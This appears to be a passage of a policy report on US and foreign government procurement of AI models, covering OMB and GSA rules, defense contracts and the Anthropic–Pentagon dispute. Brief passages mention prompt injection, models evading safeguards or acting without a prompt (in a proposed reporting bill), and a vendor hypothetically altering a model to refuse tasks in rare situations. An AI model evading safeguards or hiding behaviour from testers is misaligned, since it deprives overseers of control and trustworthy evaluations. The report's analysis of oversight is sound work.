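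OMB turned the principles into purchasing requirements on December 11, 2025, in the memorandum on unbiased AI, M-26-04, which supplements M-25-22. Unlike the high-impact rules, it covers every large language model that an agency procures, however the agency plans to use it. In each solicitation the agency must request four things:

1. the acceptable use policy;
2. a model, system and/or data card;
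3. resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
4. a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an inbox.

The card is the only one of these likely to contain a dangerous-capability evaluation, but OMB does not list risks that a card must cover. Read literally, the "and/or" would also let a vendor supply only a data card, which describes the data behind a model and need not report any test of what the model can do.

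An agency may ask for more if it thinks the intended use warrants it, and OMB suggests that models facing the public might. The optional disclosures fall into four groups:

- **Training and configuration.** These include steps that affect factual accuracy, the standing instructions given to the model, the kinds of output that safety filters restrict, red teaming for bias, development work abroad, and changes made to comply with another government's rules.
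- **Evaluations.** The vendor can supply results and methods from its bias tests, along with scores for helpfulness, honesty and accuracy.
- **Customer controls.** Examples are adjustable instructions and filters, tools for comparing models, and features that make a model cite its sources.
- **Changes by a middleman.** A vendor that did not develop the model can disclose any filters, instructions or further training that it added.

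The item on safety filters comes closest to addressing catastrophic misuse. A vendor might answer that its filters block questions about pathogens or malware, but the agency would not learn how often they succeed. OMB also says requests for extra information should focus on matters "directly relevant to the Principles". A question about how the model handles disputed elections fits that instruction far better than one about nerve agents.

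OMB wants agencies to treat the requirements as material, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct noncompliance. The memorandum exempts national security systems and models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source license, though agencies should do their own checks on those models.

M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027, two years after its issue, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. A developer planning its testing several years ahead cannot assume that agencies will still have to ask for a card.

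Two passages in M-26-04 bear on what OMB could have done about misuse. The first excludes agencies' work on general-purpose tests, including methods for "red-teaming AI capabilities", so public testing of dangerous models proceeds separately from these purchasing rules, as do the voluntary evaluations under Executive Order 14409. The second, a footnote, lets agencies use the disclosures "more broadly" in judging offers if the solicitation includes suitable evaluation factors. An agency could therefore give credit for a card with a good biological evaluation, but the memorandum does not instruct it to.

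### The GSA clause from draft to contract

Vendors have no obligations under OMB's memoranda until an agency writes the terms into a contract. GSA's clause 552.239-7001 provides standard wording for those terms. GSA first circulated a draft in January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and another in March. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA then extended the comment period to April 3 and postponed adding the clause to its Schedule contracts.

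A revised draft followed on June 17. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments until August 3 and left open whether GSA would proceed by class deviation, formal rulemaking or both. The class deviation took effect on October 19. According to Will, contracting officers could use it immediately and could add it to existing contracts. In its general memo on these deviations, GSA (2026) says its purchasing staff "must follow" the deviation text. The text was due to enter the Schedule contracts on November 6.

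**Data protection.** The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government ownership of everything its staff typed into a system and everything the system produced. The vendor could not use this data to train models for other customers. It had to keep the data separate from other customers' data, log any access by its employees, and delete everything when the contract ended. According to PubKGroup, the June draft kept the government's ownership and the ban on training, and required notice of incidents within 72 hours.

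GSA also changed the clause's title in June, from safeguarding AI systems to safeguarding "Data within" large language models. The new title fits the October version, which, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and that model handles government data. The clause even protects records that reveal how an agency works, such as a pattern of questions that could suggest it is preparing an investigation.

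*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes objections from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA responded with an exception for fully open models, whose code, training data and parameters are all published. Contractors need not pass down the clause's foreign-control requirements for these models. Models with only published parameters do not qualify. Here GSA was concerned with who controls a model rather than whether outsiders could remove its safeguards and misuse it.

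**Factual answers.** In March, GSA proposed requiring contractors to use "commercial efforts" to follow both Unbiased AI Principles, and gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. It dropped the example in June and had removed the ban on embedding partisan judgments by October. The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The contractor is therefore not in breach merely because a chatbot invents a benefit rule, provided that the contractor took reasonable steps to prevent such errors.

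Contractors must still supply documentation and testing methods related to the principles on request, according to Will. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told Will that the new wording leaves less room for political pressure on vendors, but that an administration with an agenda could still interpret it broadly.

The government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. Will's quotation from the October clause closely matches the March draft, which required the vendor to provide an interface through which the government could run its own tests at any time.

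The March draft did not define "safety", and the word, like the phrase about other factors, is broad enough for GSA to ask a model about making pathogens or malware. The draft allowed GSA to run such tests but did not require it to. It also limited the tests to the system "as deployed and configured for government users". If a developer gave the government a version with stricter filters, a good result would reveal little about the version consumers use.

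Under the October clause, the contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that reduces safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, increases bias, or makes the model less accurate or capable. Loosening a filter on biological questions would seem to qualify, even though GSA never mentions biology. Tightening the filter might also qualify if it made the model noticeably worse at ordinary medical questions.

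In March, GSA wanted each notice to describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor had evaluated it, and any new limitations. This was about as close as the clause came to requiring a risk assessment, but a developer could have complied by explaining that it had checked the effect on accuracy. Because the notice follows the change, the public might already have had the weaker version for days.

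**Precedence over vendor terms.** Every version of the clause whose text GSA has released overrides conflicting commercial terms to some degree, but the effect depends on what else the clause permits. The March draft also gave the government a license for "any lawful Government purpose" and banned discretionary refusals, a ban the Electronic Frontier Foundation criticized. A vendor's filter against pathogen questions would have counted as discretionary unless a law required it. On a plain reading, the vendor would have had to stop applying the filter to an agency's lawful requests. It would not have had to retrain the model.

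Eighteen months earlier, Young had suggested that vendors might block "prompts asking for prohibited outputs". The two positions are compatible in principle because Young addressed uses contrary to law or policy, while the March draft covered lawful ones. In practice, a filter often cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker, so a vendor that had to serve every lawful request would probably have had to allow some requests that it now blocks.

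GSA narrowed the license in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revised version covered only the purposes of the particular contract and the product's commercially available features. That version is much easier to reconcile with a vendor's usual filters. The October clause still takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies, including terms that users accept by clicking. The Pentagon, by contrast, has ordered that its own contracts allow any lawful use.

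**Remedies.** The March draft let the government suspend a system until the vendor fixed performance problems. The contractor had to pay reasonable decommissioning costs only if the government terminated the contract over a violation of the Unbiased AI Principles, so a contractor whose model gave out weapons advice would not have owed them on that ground. According to Crowell & Moring, the June version added written notice, a chance to correct the problem and a cap on liability.

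In October, Will reported that GSA had set the cap at 25 percent of the affected order, so a contractor with a $400,000 order would pay at most $100,000 of these costs. The contractor must also report its own material violations of the clause within 72 hours. The government can now suspend use of the model "at any time", without waiting for a performance problem. If an official learned on Monday that a model was giving useful advice on nerve agents, the agency could stop using it the same day, but people outside the government could continue to use it.

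### The demands by class of harm

The table below sorts the main demands by the four classes of harm. The verb used for each demand matters as much as its topic, because an agency can ignore something it is only encouraged to request.

| Rule | Reliability | Bias | Security | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-18, from Young (rescinded) | Requirements must include "safeguards against inaccurate outputs, confabulations, drift" | Agencies should "require vendors to identify potential AI biases" | Contracts should address agency rules "on protecting data" | Agencies are "encouraged" to seek tests for "Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Information" |
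| M-25-22, from OMB, with M-25-21 | Terms must let agencies "regularly monitor and evaluate" performance | Agencies must "consider and mitigate, as appropriate," risks to civil rights | Contracts must "permanently prohibit" training on nonpublic agency data without consent | No specific demand in the main text |
| Executive Order 14319 with M-26-04, from OMB | Models "shall be truthful" on factual questions | Models shall be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" | No general duty to protect agency data | No specific demand; cards often include "identified risks and mitigations" |
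| October GSA clause, as quoted by Will | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" | The government may assess "bias" and "unsolicited ideological content" | Service providers may access government data "only to the extent necessary" | No named weapon or attack; the government may assess "safety", and vendors must report weaker guardrails |

The last column lists options, while the others mostly list duties. The current rules contain words that permit an official to investigate catastrophic misuse, chiefly "safety" and "other factors determined by the Government", but nothing that would suggest the subject to an official who had never thought about it.

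### A chatbot bought through a reseller

Suppose the benefits agency orders its letter-writing chatbot from a reseller, under a Schedule contract that includes the clause. Another company developed the model and runs it on its own servers.

The agency first decides whether the use is high-impact. It probably isn't high-impact if caseworkers have already decided each claim and check every letter before it goes out. If the agency wants the chatbot to recommend which claims to refuse, it probably is, and the reseller will have to help with an impact assessment, which would cover wrongly refused claims rather than weapons.

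The reseller's offer includes the four items that OMB requires agencies to request. The reseller can probably download three of them from the developer's website: an acceptable use policy, a system card and some user guides. The fourth is an email address for complaints about biased answers, which the reseller adds. Because the letters go to the public, the agency also asks for the developer's bias test results. The reseller has never tested the model itself, so it may have nothing to send if the developer won't cooperate.

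The GSA clause applies after the award. Because the developer receives the agency's prompts, it counts as a subcontractor handling government data, and the reseller must pass the clause's duties down to it. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the reseller can show compliance with attestations from subcontractors and records of its own checks. An attestation is a signed statement, so most of what the agency receives at this stage is the developer's own claims.

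If a cloud company ran the model instead, the clause might not reach the developer. The reseller would still have to report weaker guardrails, but it might learn of them only from the developer's public release notes, if the developer mentioned them there.

Suppose the developer has tested whether its model can help a novice make a biological weapon and has described the test in its system card, which the agency receives with the offer. No current rule requires that description. The offer would still satisfy M-26-04 if the developer had left the description out, put the results in a separate confidential report, or never run the test.

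Under the standard civilian terms, the agency receives a biological evaluation only because the system card already contains one. The agency could instead request one in its solicitation or give credit for one when comparing offers. The government could also run its own test under the GSA clause. All of these steps are optional, and an agency whose mission is to send out correct letters has little reason to take them.

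M-24-18 might not have changed the result for this order. Its red-teaming conditions covered generative AI bought for general purposes, not for a specific or narrow use, so they might not have applied to a chatbot that only drafts benefit letters. If the agency had bought the same model as an assistant for all its offices, the contract would have had to require red-teaming results, and OMB would have encouraged the agency to ask that those results cover biological weapons.

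## What US defense and intelligence contracts require

Defense and intelligence agencies buy from the same few AI developers as civilian agencies, but OMB's memoranda exempt their national security systems. A vendor's duties come instead from terms it negotiates with the buyer, security rules for suppliers of sensitive systems, and the annual defense authorization act. Most of these duties protect the military's missions or the model itself. The best-known dispute over the contracts, between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, was about what the government may do with a model, not whether outsiders could misuse it.

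### The agreements and what is public about them

In 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, made separate agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The purchases included access to large language models, cloud infrastructure and agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies could not count on receiving the full $200 million. The department committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing, according to its notice of the agreement.

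The contracts' parties, maximum values and general purposes are public, but much less is public about what each vendor must test, which safeguards it must keep and who may change them.

Anthropic's dealings with the Defense Department are the best documented because the company sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) draws on sworn statements and on emails between the two sides. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The July 2025 agreement covered two years of work to bring AI into the department's operations.

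In May 2026 the department announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. The companies were SpaceX (which had acquired xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was not among them. According to Vincent, the companies agreed to supply their AI "for lawful operational use". That phrase helps to settle who decides how the military uses a model, but it doesn't cover how the model is tested beforehand.

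### Testing the model and guarding it

The Defense Department checks the models it deploys far more thoroughly than a civilian agency that relies on a developer's system card. Before the department approves a new version of Claude for operational use, it and the cloud companies that host the model run security tests and independent evaluations. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behavior with model baselines and human responses. The California court found that Anthropic does not perform or supervise these evaluations and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

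These tests, like civilian tests on realistic data, are unlikely to show whether the model could help an amateur make a nerve agent. A tester could add prompts about weapons, but the court described no such prompts.

Security reviews begin before a model is delivered and help protect government data from spies and intruders. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, GSA and the Defense Department authorized Claude under FedRAMP at the highest levels for unclassified and controlled unclassified information.

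The department also has its own AI policies. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons leave commanders and operators appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and calls for realistic testing before the military fields them. A 2024 manual covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems more broadly. The department's 2020 ethical principles for AI are that systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Like OMB's memoranda, these policies bind a vendor only if an official writes them into the vendor's contract. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" about responsible AI in place of "Utopian Idealism".

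Congress has been more specific about security. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to put the resulting requirements into its purchasing regulations. The framework must address disloyal insiders at the developer, poisoned training data, tampering and theft. Section 1512 calls for a department-wide policy on securing AI systems, and Section 1532 bars AI from DeepSeek and certain other foreign companies from the department's systems.

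Section 1533 of the same act creates a team to oversee the department's AI models and gives it until June 2027 to produce a common framework for assessing them, with standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use. The framework could include dangerous-capability evaluations, but most of the subjects Congress chose concern the department's own use of the models.

Intelligence agencies disclose less about their contracts. Their published AI ethics principles, also from 2020, include respecting the law, keeping people accountable, reducing bias and making systems secure. The intelligence part of the fiscal 2026 act directs the National Security Agency to write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage. Developers may find the playbook useful, but it is guidance, not a contract requirement. The 2024 national security memorandum on AI provided for government tests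 of commercial models for cyber, biological and nuclear risks, but it did not make those tests a condition of purchase.

| Rule or practice | Performance in the mission | Security of the model or system | Misuse by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before each deployment of Claude | Yes, with realistic prompts | Yes | None described by the court |
| Facility clearance and FedRAMP authorization | No | Yes | No |
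| Directive 3000.09 and the 2024 test manual | Yes | In part | No |
| Fiscal 2026 act, Section 1513 | No | Yes | Only by making theft harder |
| Fiscal 2026 act, Section 1533 | Yes | Yes | Possible, but not a stated subject |
| Intelligence ethics principles | Yes | Yes | No |
| National Security Agency playbook | No | Yes | Only by making theft harder |

Preventing theft helps prevent catastrophic misuse. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, can run the model on private computers and train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot cut off their access. A vendor that protects its weights may still know little about what customers could do with the model through ordinary accounts, and Section 1513 does not require it to find out.

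### What an any-lawful-use term changes

A developer can limit how a customer uses its model through trained refusals, filters, or promises the customer makes under an acceptable use policy. An "any lawful use" term cancels those promises. The rest of the contract determines whether the developer must also remove trained refusals or filters.

Hegseth's January strategy ordered the term into the department's AI contracts. Supporters of the term argue that Congress, the courts and elected leaders should set the limits on military power. They add that a company's managers don't answer to the people the military defends and could change their policy in the middle of a war. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department* that when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system, commanders cannot be sure the system will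 be available.

The argument against permitting every lawful use is that a lawful use can still be a bad idea. No US statute bans autonomous weapons outright. The requirement for human judgment is in a directive that the department can rewrite, so a contract that permits every lawful use would permit more if the department relaxed the directive. In the case of surveillance, an agency may lawfully hold many separate records about a person, and a model could combine such records into detailed profiles of millions of people at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

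The two sides may have been closer on policy than they sounded. WFMD, a Maryland radio station, quotes the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February 2026 that the department "has no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the department could have accepted both restrictions with little change to its plans. It objected to giving a supplier any say in such decisions.

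### How the Anthropic dispute developed

The disagreement began in fall 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform for staff. According to the California court, the department told Anthropic to remove all of its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but refused to drop the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

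From December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026, Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The emails were courteous and included draft contract language. Amodei argued against autonomous warfare largely because Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet do such work reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

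Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had other vendors who had never raised them. If Anthropic did not agree to lift its restrictions by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without them. It is hard to reconcile labeling a company too dangerous to buy from with forcing it to sell because its product is essential.

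Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Civilian agencies acted quickly. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, and the Treasury and State Departments cut ties with the company.

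Michael wrote a four-page memo afterwards, on March 2, and Hegseth relied on it when he signed the formal determination on March 3. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also cited the company's insistence on restrictions, its statements to the press, and an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

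The evidence for the memo's claims is uneven. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The company also cannot see the department's prompts. It was also undisputed that Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the operation. The department has a better argument in Michael's account of the negotiations. He said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the department call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. If that is accurate, a commander might have had to call the company in an emergency, and the department would understandably reject that arrangement.

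### Two statutes and two rulings

The department relied on two supply-chain laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. One, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert those systems. Challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

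The California district court blocked the government's measures on March 26 while the case continued, and on August 27 it ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252 and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government still argued that Anthropic could not be trusted, because the company might secretly alter a future version. The court said the department remained free to choose another vendor.

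The D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a conflict. On September 25 they ruled for the department, two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law to cover the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. It accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that they made no difference.

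The two courts also differed over new versions of the model. Anthropic said it had no remote switch. The D.C. Circuit's majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. The California court had pointed out that the department and its contractors test every new model before using it, and that the government had not explained in the record why those tests would miss a hidden change. Tests with realistic prompts would probably expose a model that refused common military tasks, but they could miss a refusal that appeared only in rare situations.

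On the First Amendment, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

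Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary almost unchecked power over contractors, even where nothing suggests hostility or a bad motive. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

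The result is split going into December 2026. The California ruling set aside the designation under Section 3252, the order to civilian agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated business. The designation under the 2018 law stands unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. It allows the department to keep removing Claude from its systems. It also allows the department to bar the use of Anthropic's products in defense work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

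### The terms OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic and said publicly that the agreement respected similar red lines. Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He runs a competitor that had just lost its place as a supplier, so his description is weak evidence about what the contract does.

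All three companies now have agreements that allow lawful operational use, with xAI covered through SpaceX. A contract can permit every lawful use and also describe certain uses as unlawful or unintended to reassure the vendor's staff and the public. Such language restricts the government only if it goes beyond existing law and gives the company some remedy. A promise to obey surveillance law adds little, because the government already has to obey it. Anthropic's two restrictions, by contrast, would have applied even to lawful operations.

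The companies may also differ in how they deliver their models. A vendor that runs filters on its own cloud servers can stop a request, but it mostly loses that ability if it hands over the model for the department to run on a closed network. Two companies could therefore sign identical any-lawful-use terms and leave the government with quite different models in practice. Readers cannot tell from the phrase shared by the May 2026 agreements which safeguards each company kept or whether it promised to adjust them on request.

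### Did the government buy weaker safeguards?

In Anthropic's case it did, but before the dispute and with the company's agreement. According to the California court, the version of Claude that businesses and consumers use has three layers of protection: training to follow human values and intentions, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes step in, and a usage policy that customers must accept.

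Claude Gov has less protection in at least two of these layers. Its monitoring gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene or change how the model behaves, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for defense customers was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. It also allowed offensive cyber operations, so a military unit could use Claude for work that would count as misuse if a criminal did it.

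A weaker filter is sometimes appropriate. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its suppliers to make the model usable for an organization with that mission and expertise. Disease researchers have good reasons to ask questions that would look alarming from a stranger, so a developer can reasonably treat them differently once it knows who they are.

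The any-lawful-use term would have allowed the department more uses, but it would not have changed any of this technology or made the model more compliant. The two restrictions that Anthropic defended, which the term would have removed, were "a purely contractual limit", in the court's words. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used the model. They still had some value, because a military lawyer who reads that a contract forbids a use has a reason to stop it, and a company that learns of a violation can object or decline to supply the next version.

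The public evidence therefore partly supports the broader claim that the department, as a buyer, pushes vendors to weaken their safeguards. The department clearly wanted a model that would do intelligence and military work, and Anthropic supplied one. But the evidence concerns a version for vetted users on government systems, and nothing in it suggests that the department asked Anthropic to weaken the safeguards on the version everyone else uses.

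### From military use to misuse by the public

Limits on government use are meant to stop a powerful customer from turning a model on citizens or letting it choose whom to kill, while safeguards against public misuse are meant to stop a terrorist or criminal from getting help with a pathogen or a cyberattack. A company could accept every lawful military use and still have excellent filters for consumers, or refuse all military work and have poor ones.

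Separate versions largely keep changes made for government customers from affecting the public. When Anthropic changes Claude Gov, users of the commercial product still get the commercial safeguards. This separation is weaker for trained behavior, because a company that wants to save money may prefer to train one model for everybody. If a large customer objected to certain refusals, that company would have a reason to train fewer of them into the shared model and rely on filters it can switch on for the public. Nothing in the Anthropic record shows this happening.

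Insiders are a more direct concern. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a researcher at an Army biodefense laboratory, so a trusted government employee can be the attacker. Under the arrangement for Claude Gov, no filter would block such a person's request for help. The risk scores might reveal the request, but only if someone with access to them looked. A contract that accepts weaker filters could reasonably require the agency to review those scores, since the developer cannot.

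The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law could also matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared changes that would stop Claude from performing functions it considers "contractually authorized and necessary". On that reasoning, the risk does not have to involve surveillance or weapons. If a vendor trained its next model to refuse detailed questions about pathogens, and a military laboratory needed the answers, the vendor could not cite its motive as a defense, because the majority held that motive is irrelevant. The department would still have to conclude that the refusals endangered national security. A designation over such a safeguard seems unlikely, because the department has an obvious interest in keeping weapons advice away from terrorists, but a cautious supplier might still hesitate to add refusals to a government model.

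This concern does not easily apply to the consumer version, because a filter on a public chatbot does not deny the military anything. The department's case was about Claude in its own information systems, whether the department or its contractors put it there.

Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions could chill debate among the people who best understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". Anthropic kept speaking out, though it estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. But a smaller company might learn from the episode not to share its doubts about a model, even though buyers need to know about them.

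Anthropic and the government continued to cooperate on dangerous capabilities after the break. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced a program to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing the model outside the company, and later gave government partners access. The National Security Agency had begun using it around the same time, according to news reports that the court cited. So the government could call a company a supply-chain risk and still want to know what its most capable model could do to computer networks, and Anthropic had reasons to share that information that did not depend on winning a Pentagon contract.

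### Congress and the contracts still to come

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would make large AI contractors report more to the Defense Department. According to Vincent, the bill would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue regulations for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Those companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their model weights and training, any theft or sabotage, and "concerning" behavior by their models, including evading safeguards and acting without a prompt.

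A company would have 72 hours after discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights. It would have seven days to report a vulnerability or worrying behavior after finding it to be material. At least every 90 days, it would have to certify that its earlier disclosures were still accurate and complete. An omission could make a certification false, so a company's silence would be informative.

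The bill's stated purpose is to protect the department's systems, missions, personnel and supply chains, so it mainly concerns the security of the model. It could still produce evidence about misuse. If a company found that people were repeatedly getting past its filter on biological weapons, the regulations might well require it to report this as an evasion of safeguards. That would depend largely on whether the secretary counted evasions by the public or only those that affected military users.

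As Vincent describes it, the bill would also require companies to report only what they already know, not to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer that tested thoroughly would therefore have more problems to report than one that had barely tested. Congress could correct this by requiring a minimum set of tests along with the disclosures.

The $100 million threshold also needs a clear definition. The 2025 agreements, each worth up to $200 million, would meet it if the contract ceiling counts, but might not if only money the department has committed counts. A developer that sells through a cloud company or an integrator might also fall below the threshold unless the regulations count its indirect sales toward the total.

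Congress usually passes measures like this in the annual defense authorization act, but the act for fiscal 2027 was not yet law in the fall. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version the House had passed with the one the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. In November, *Defense, 2027*, from the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, still cited the act by its Senate bill number.

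The House and Senate bills differ on how much to ask of vendors. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds the House more favorable to industry and the Senate more inclined to demand reports. Section 803 of the House bill would limit which standard contract clauses apply to commercial products. Frontier models are usually commercial products, so a broad limit could make it harder to use standard clauses to place new duties on AI vendors. The Senate bill would test appointing experts to help programs buy commercial products, which might address the shortage of people who can judge a vendor's evidence.

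*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls for adding provisions to the act that make the department protect safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops AI-enabled capabilities. These provisions could settle by statute some of what Anthropic tried to settle by contract, and they would apply to every supplier's model. But they would not by themselves give any supplier a new reason to test what the public could do with its model.

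## What other governments and US states require

Most governments outside the US federal system rely on optional clauses, sample questions and forms that officials fill in themselves when buying AI. South Korea goes further and tells public bodies to favor certain AI products if the suppliers have assessed them. None of these rules requires vendors to run a dangerous-capability evaluation, although Japan's checklist covers closely related topics.

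### Questions and clauses that buyers can leave out

The UK Cabinet Office's Procurement Policy Note 017, published in 2025 for central government departments and national public bodies, includes optional AI disclosure questions. Buyers can ask whether a bidder used AI to write its bid and whether the service relies on AI. The answers are for information only and are not scored. A company selling a chatbot would answer yes to the second question and describe what the AI does, but it would not have to supply any test results.

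British advice on buying AI is broader but binds no vendor until a department puts it into a contract. The 2020 Guidelines for AI Procurement recommend that a department consider a system's likely effects before inviting bids and plan how to manage it over its whole life. The AI Playbook for the UK Government, from February 2025, warns about threats such as prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into text that the model reads. Prompt injection is an attack on the department's own system, so a buyer could follow the advice carefully and still learn nothing about what a criminal could do with the same model elsewhere.

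The European Union's model contractual clauses ask much more of a supplier. Experts and public buyers in an EU-backed network published the current versions in March 2025, with a full set for high-risk AI and a lighter one for everything else. No public body has to use either. One that adopts the full set obtains by contract much of what the EU's AI Act demands of high-risk systems:

- a risk management process;
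- checks on training data;
- technical documentation and logs;
- human oversight;
- evidence of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The Act has not taken full effect, but a city that uses the clauses can already hold its supplier to these duties. The clauses leave price, liability and intellectual property to the rest of the contract.

Under the full clauses, the supplier's risk management has to cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse". In the AI Act, this phrase refers to uses outside a system's intended purpose that ordinary human behavior makes likely. If a city buys a tool that ranks housing applicants, one example would be a caseworker accepting every ranking without opening the file. The supplier could leave out of its analysis a stranger who asks the underlying model about nerve agents, because that person is not using the city's tool.

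The Act covers weapons and cyberattacks in separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Those duties apply whether or not a government buys the model.

The European Commission's work program for 2026 listed new legislation on public procurement and a Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission's stated aims included simpler purchasing and more European supply of strategic technology. A preference for European suppliers would redirect public money but would not require any supplier to test anything unless lawmakers added that requirement.

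Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model AI clauses, with guidance on when to use them. The clauses cover sellers that use AI to perform a service, such as a consultancy that drafts reports with a chatbot, and sellers that supply an AI system. An agency can use them to require the seller to disclose its use of AI, keep records and protect government data. The guidance also refers buyers to Australia's AI Ethics Principles, which include fairness, reliability and accountability. Like the EU clauses, the Australian ones bind a seller only if the buyer includes them in the contract.

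### Assessments that officials carry out

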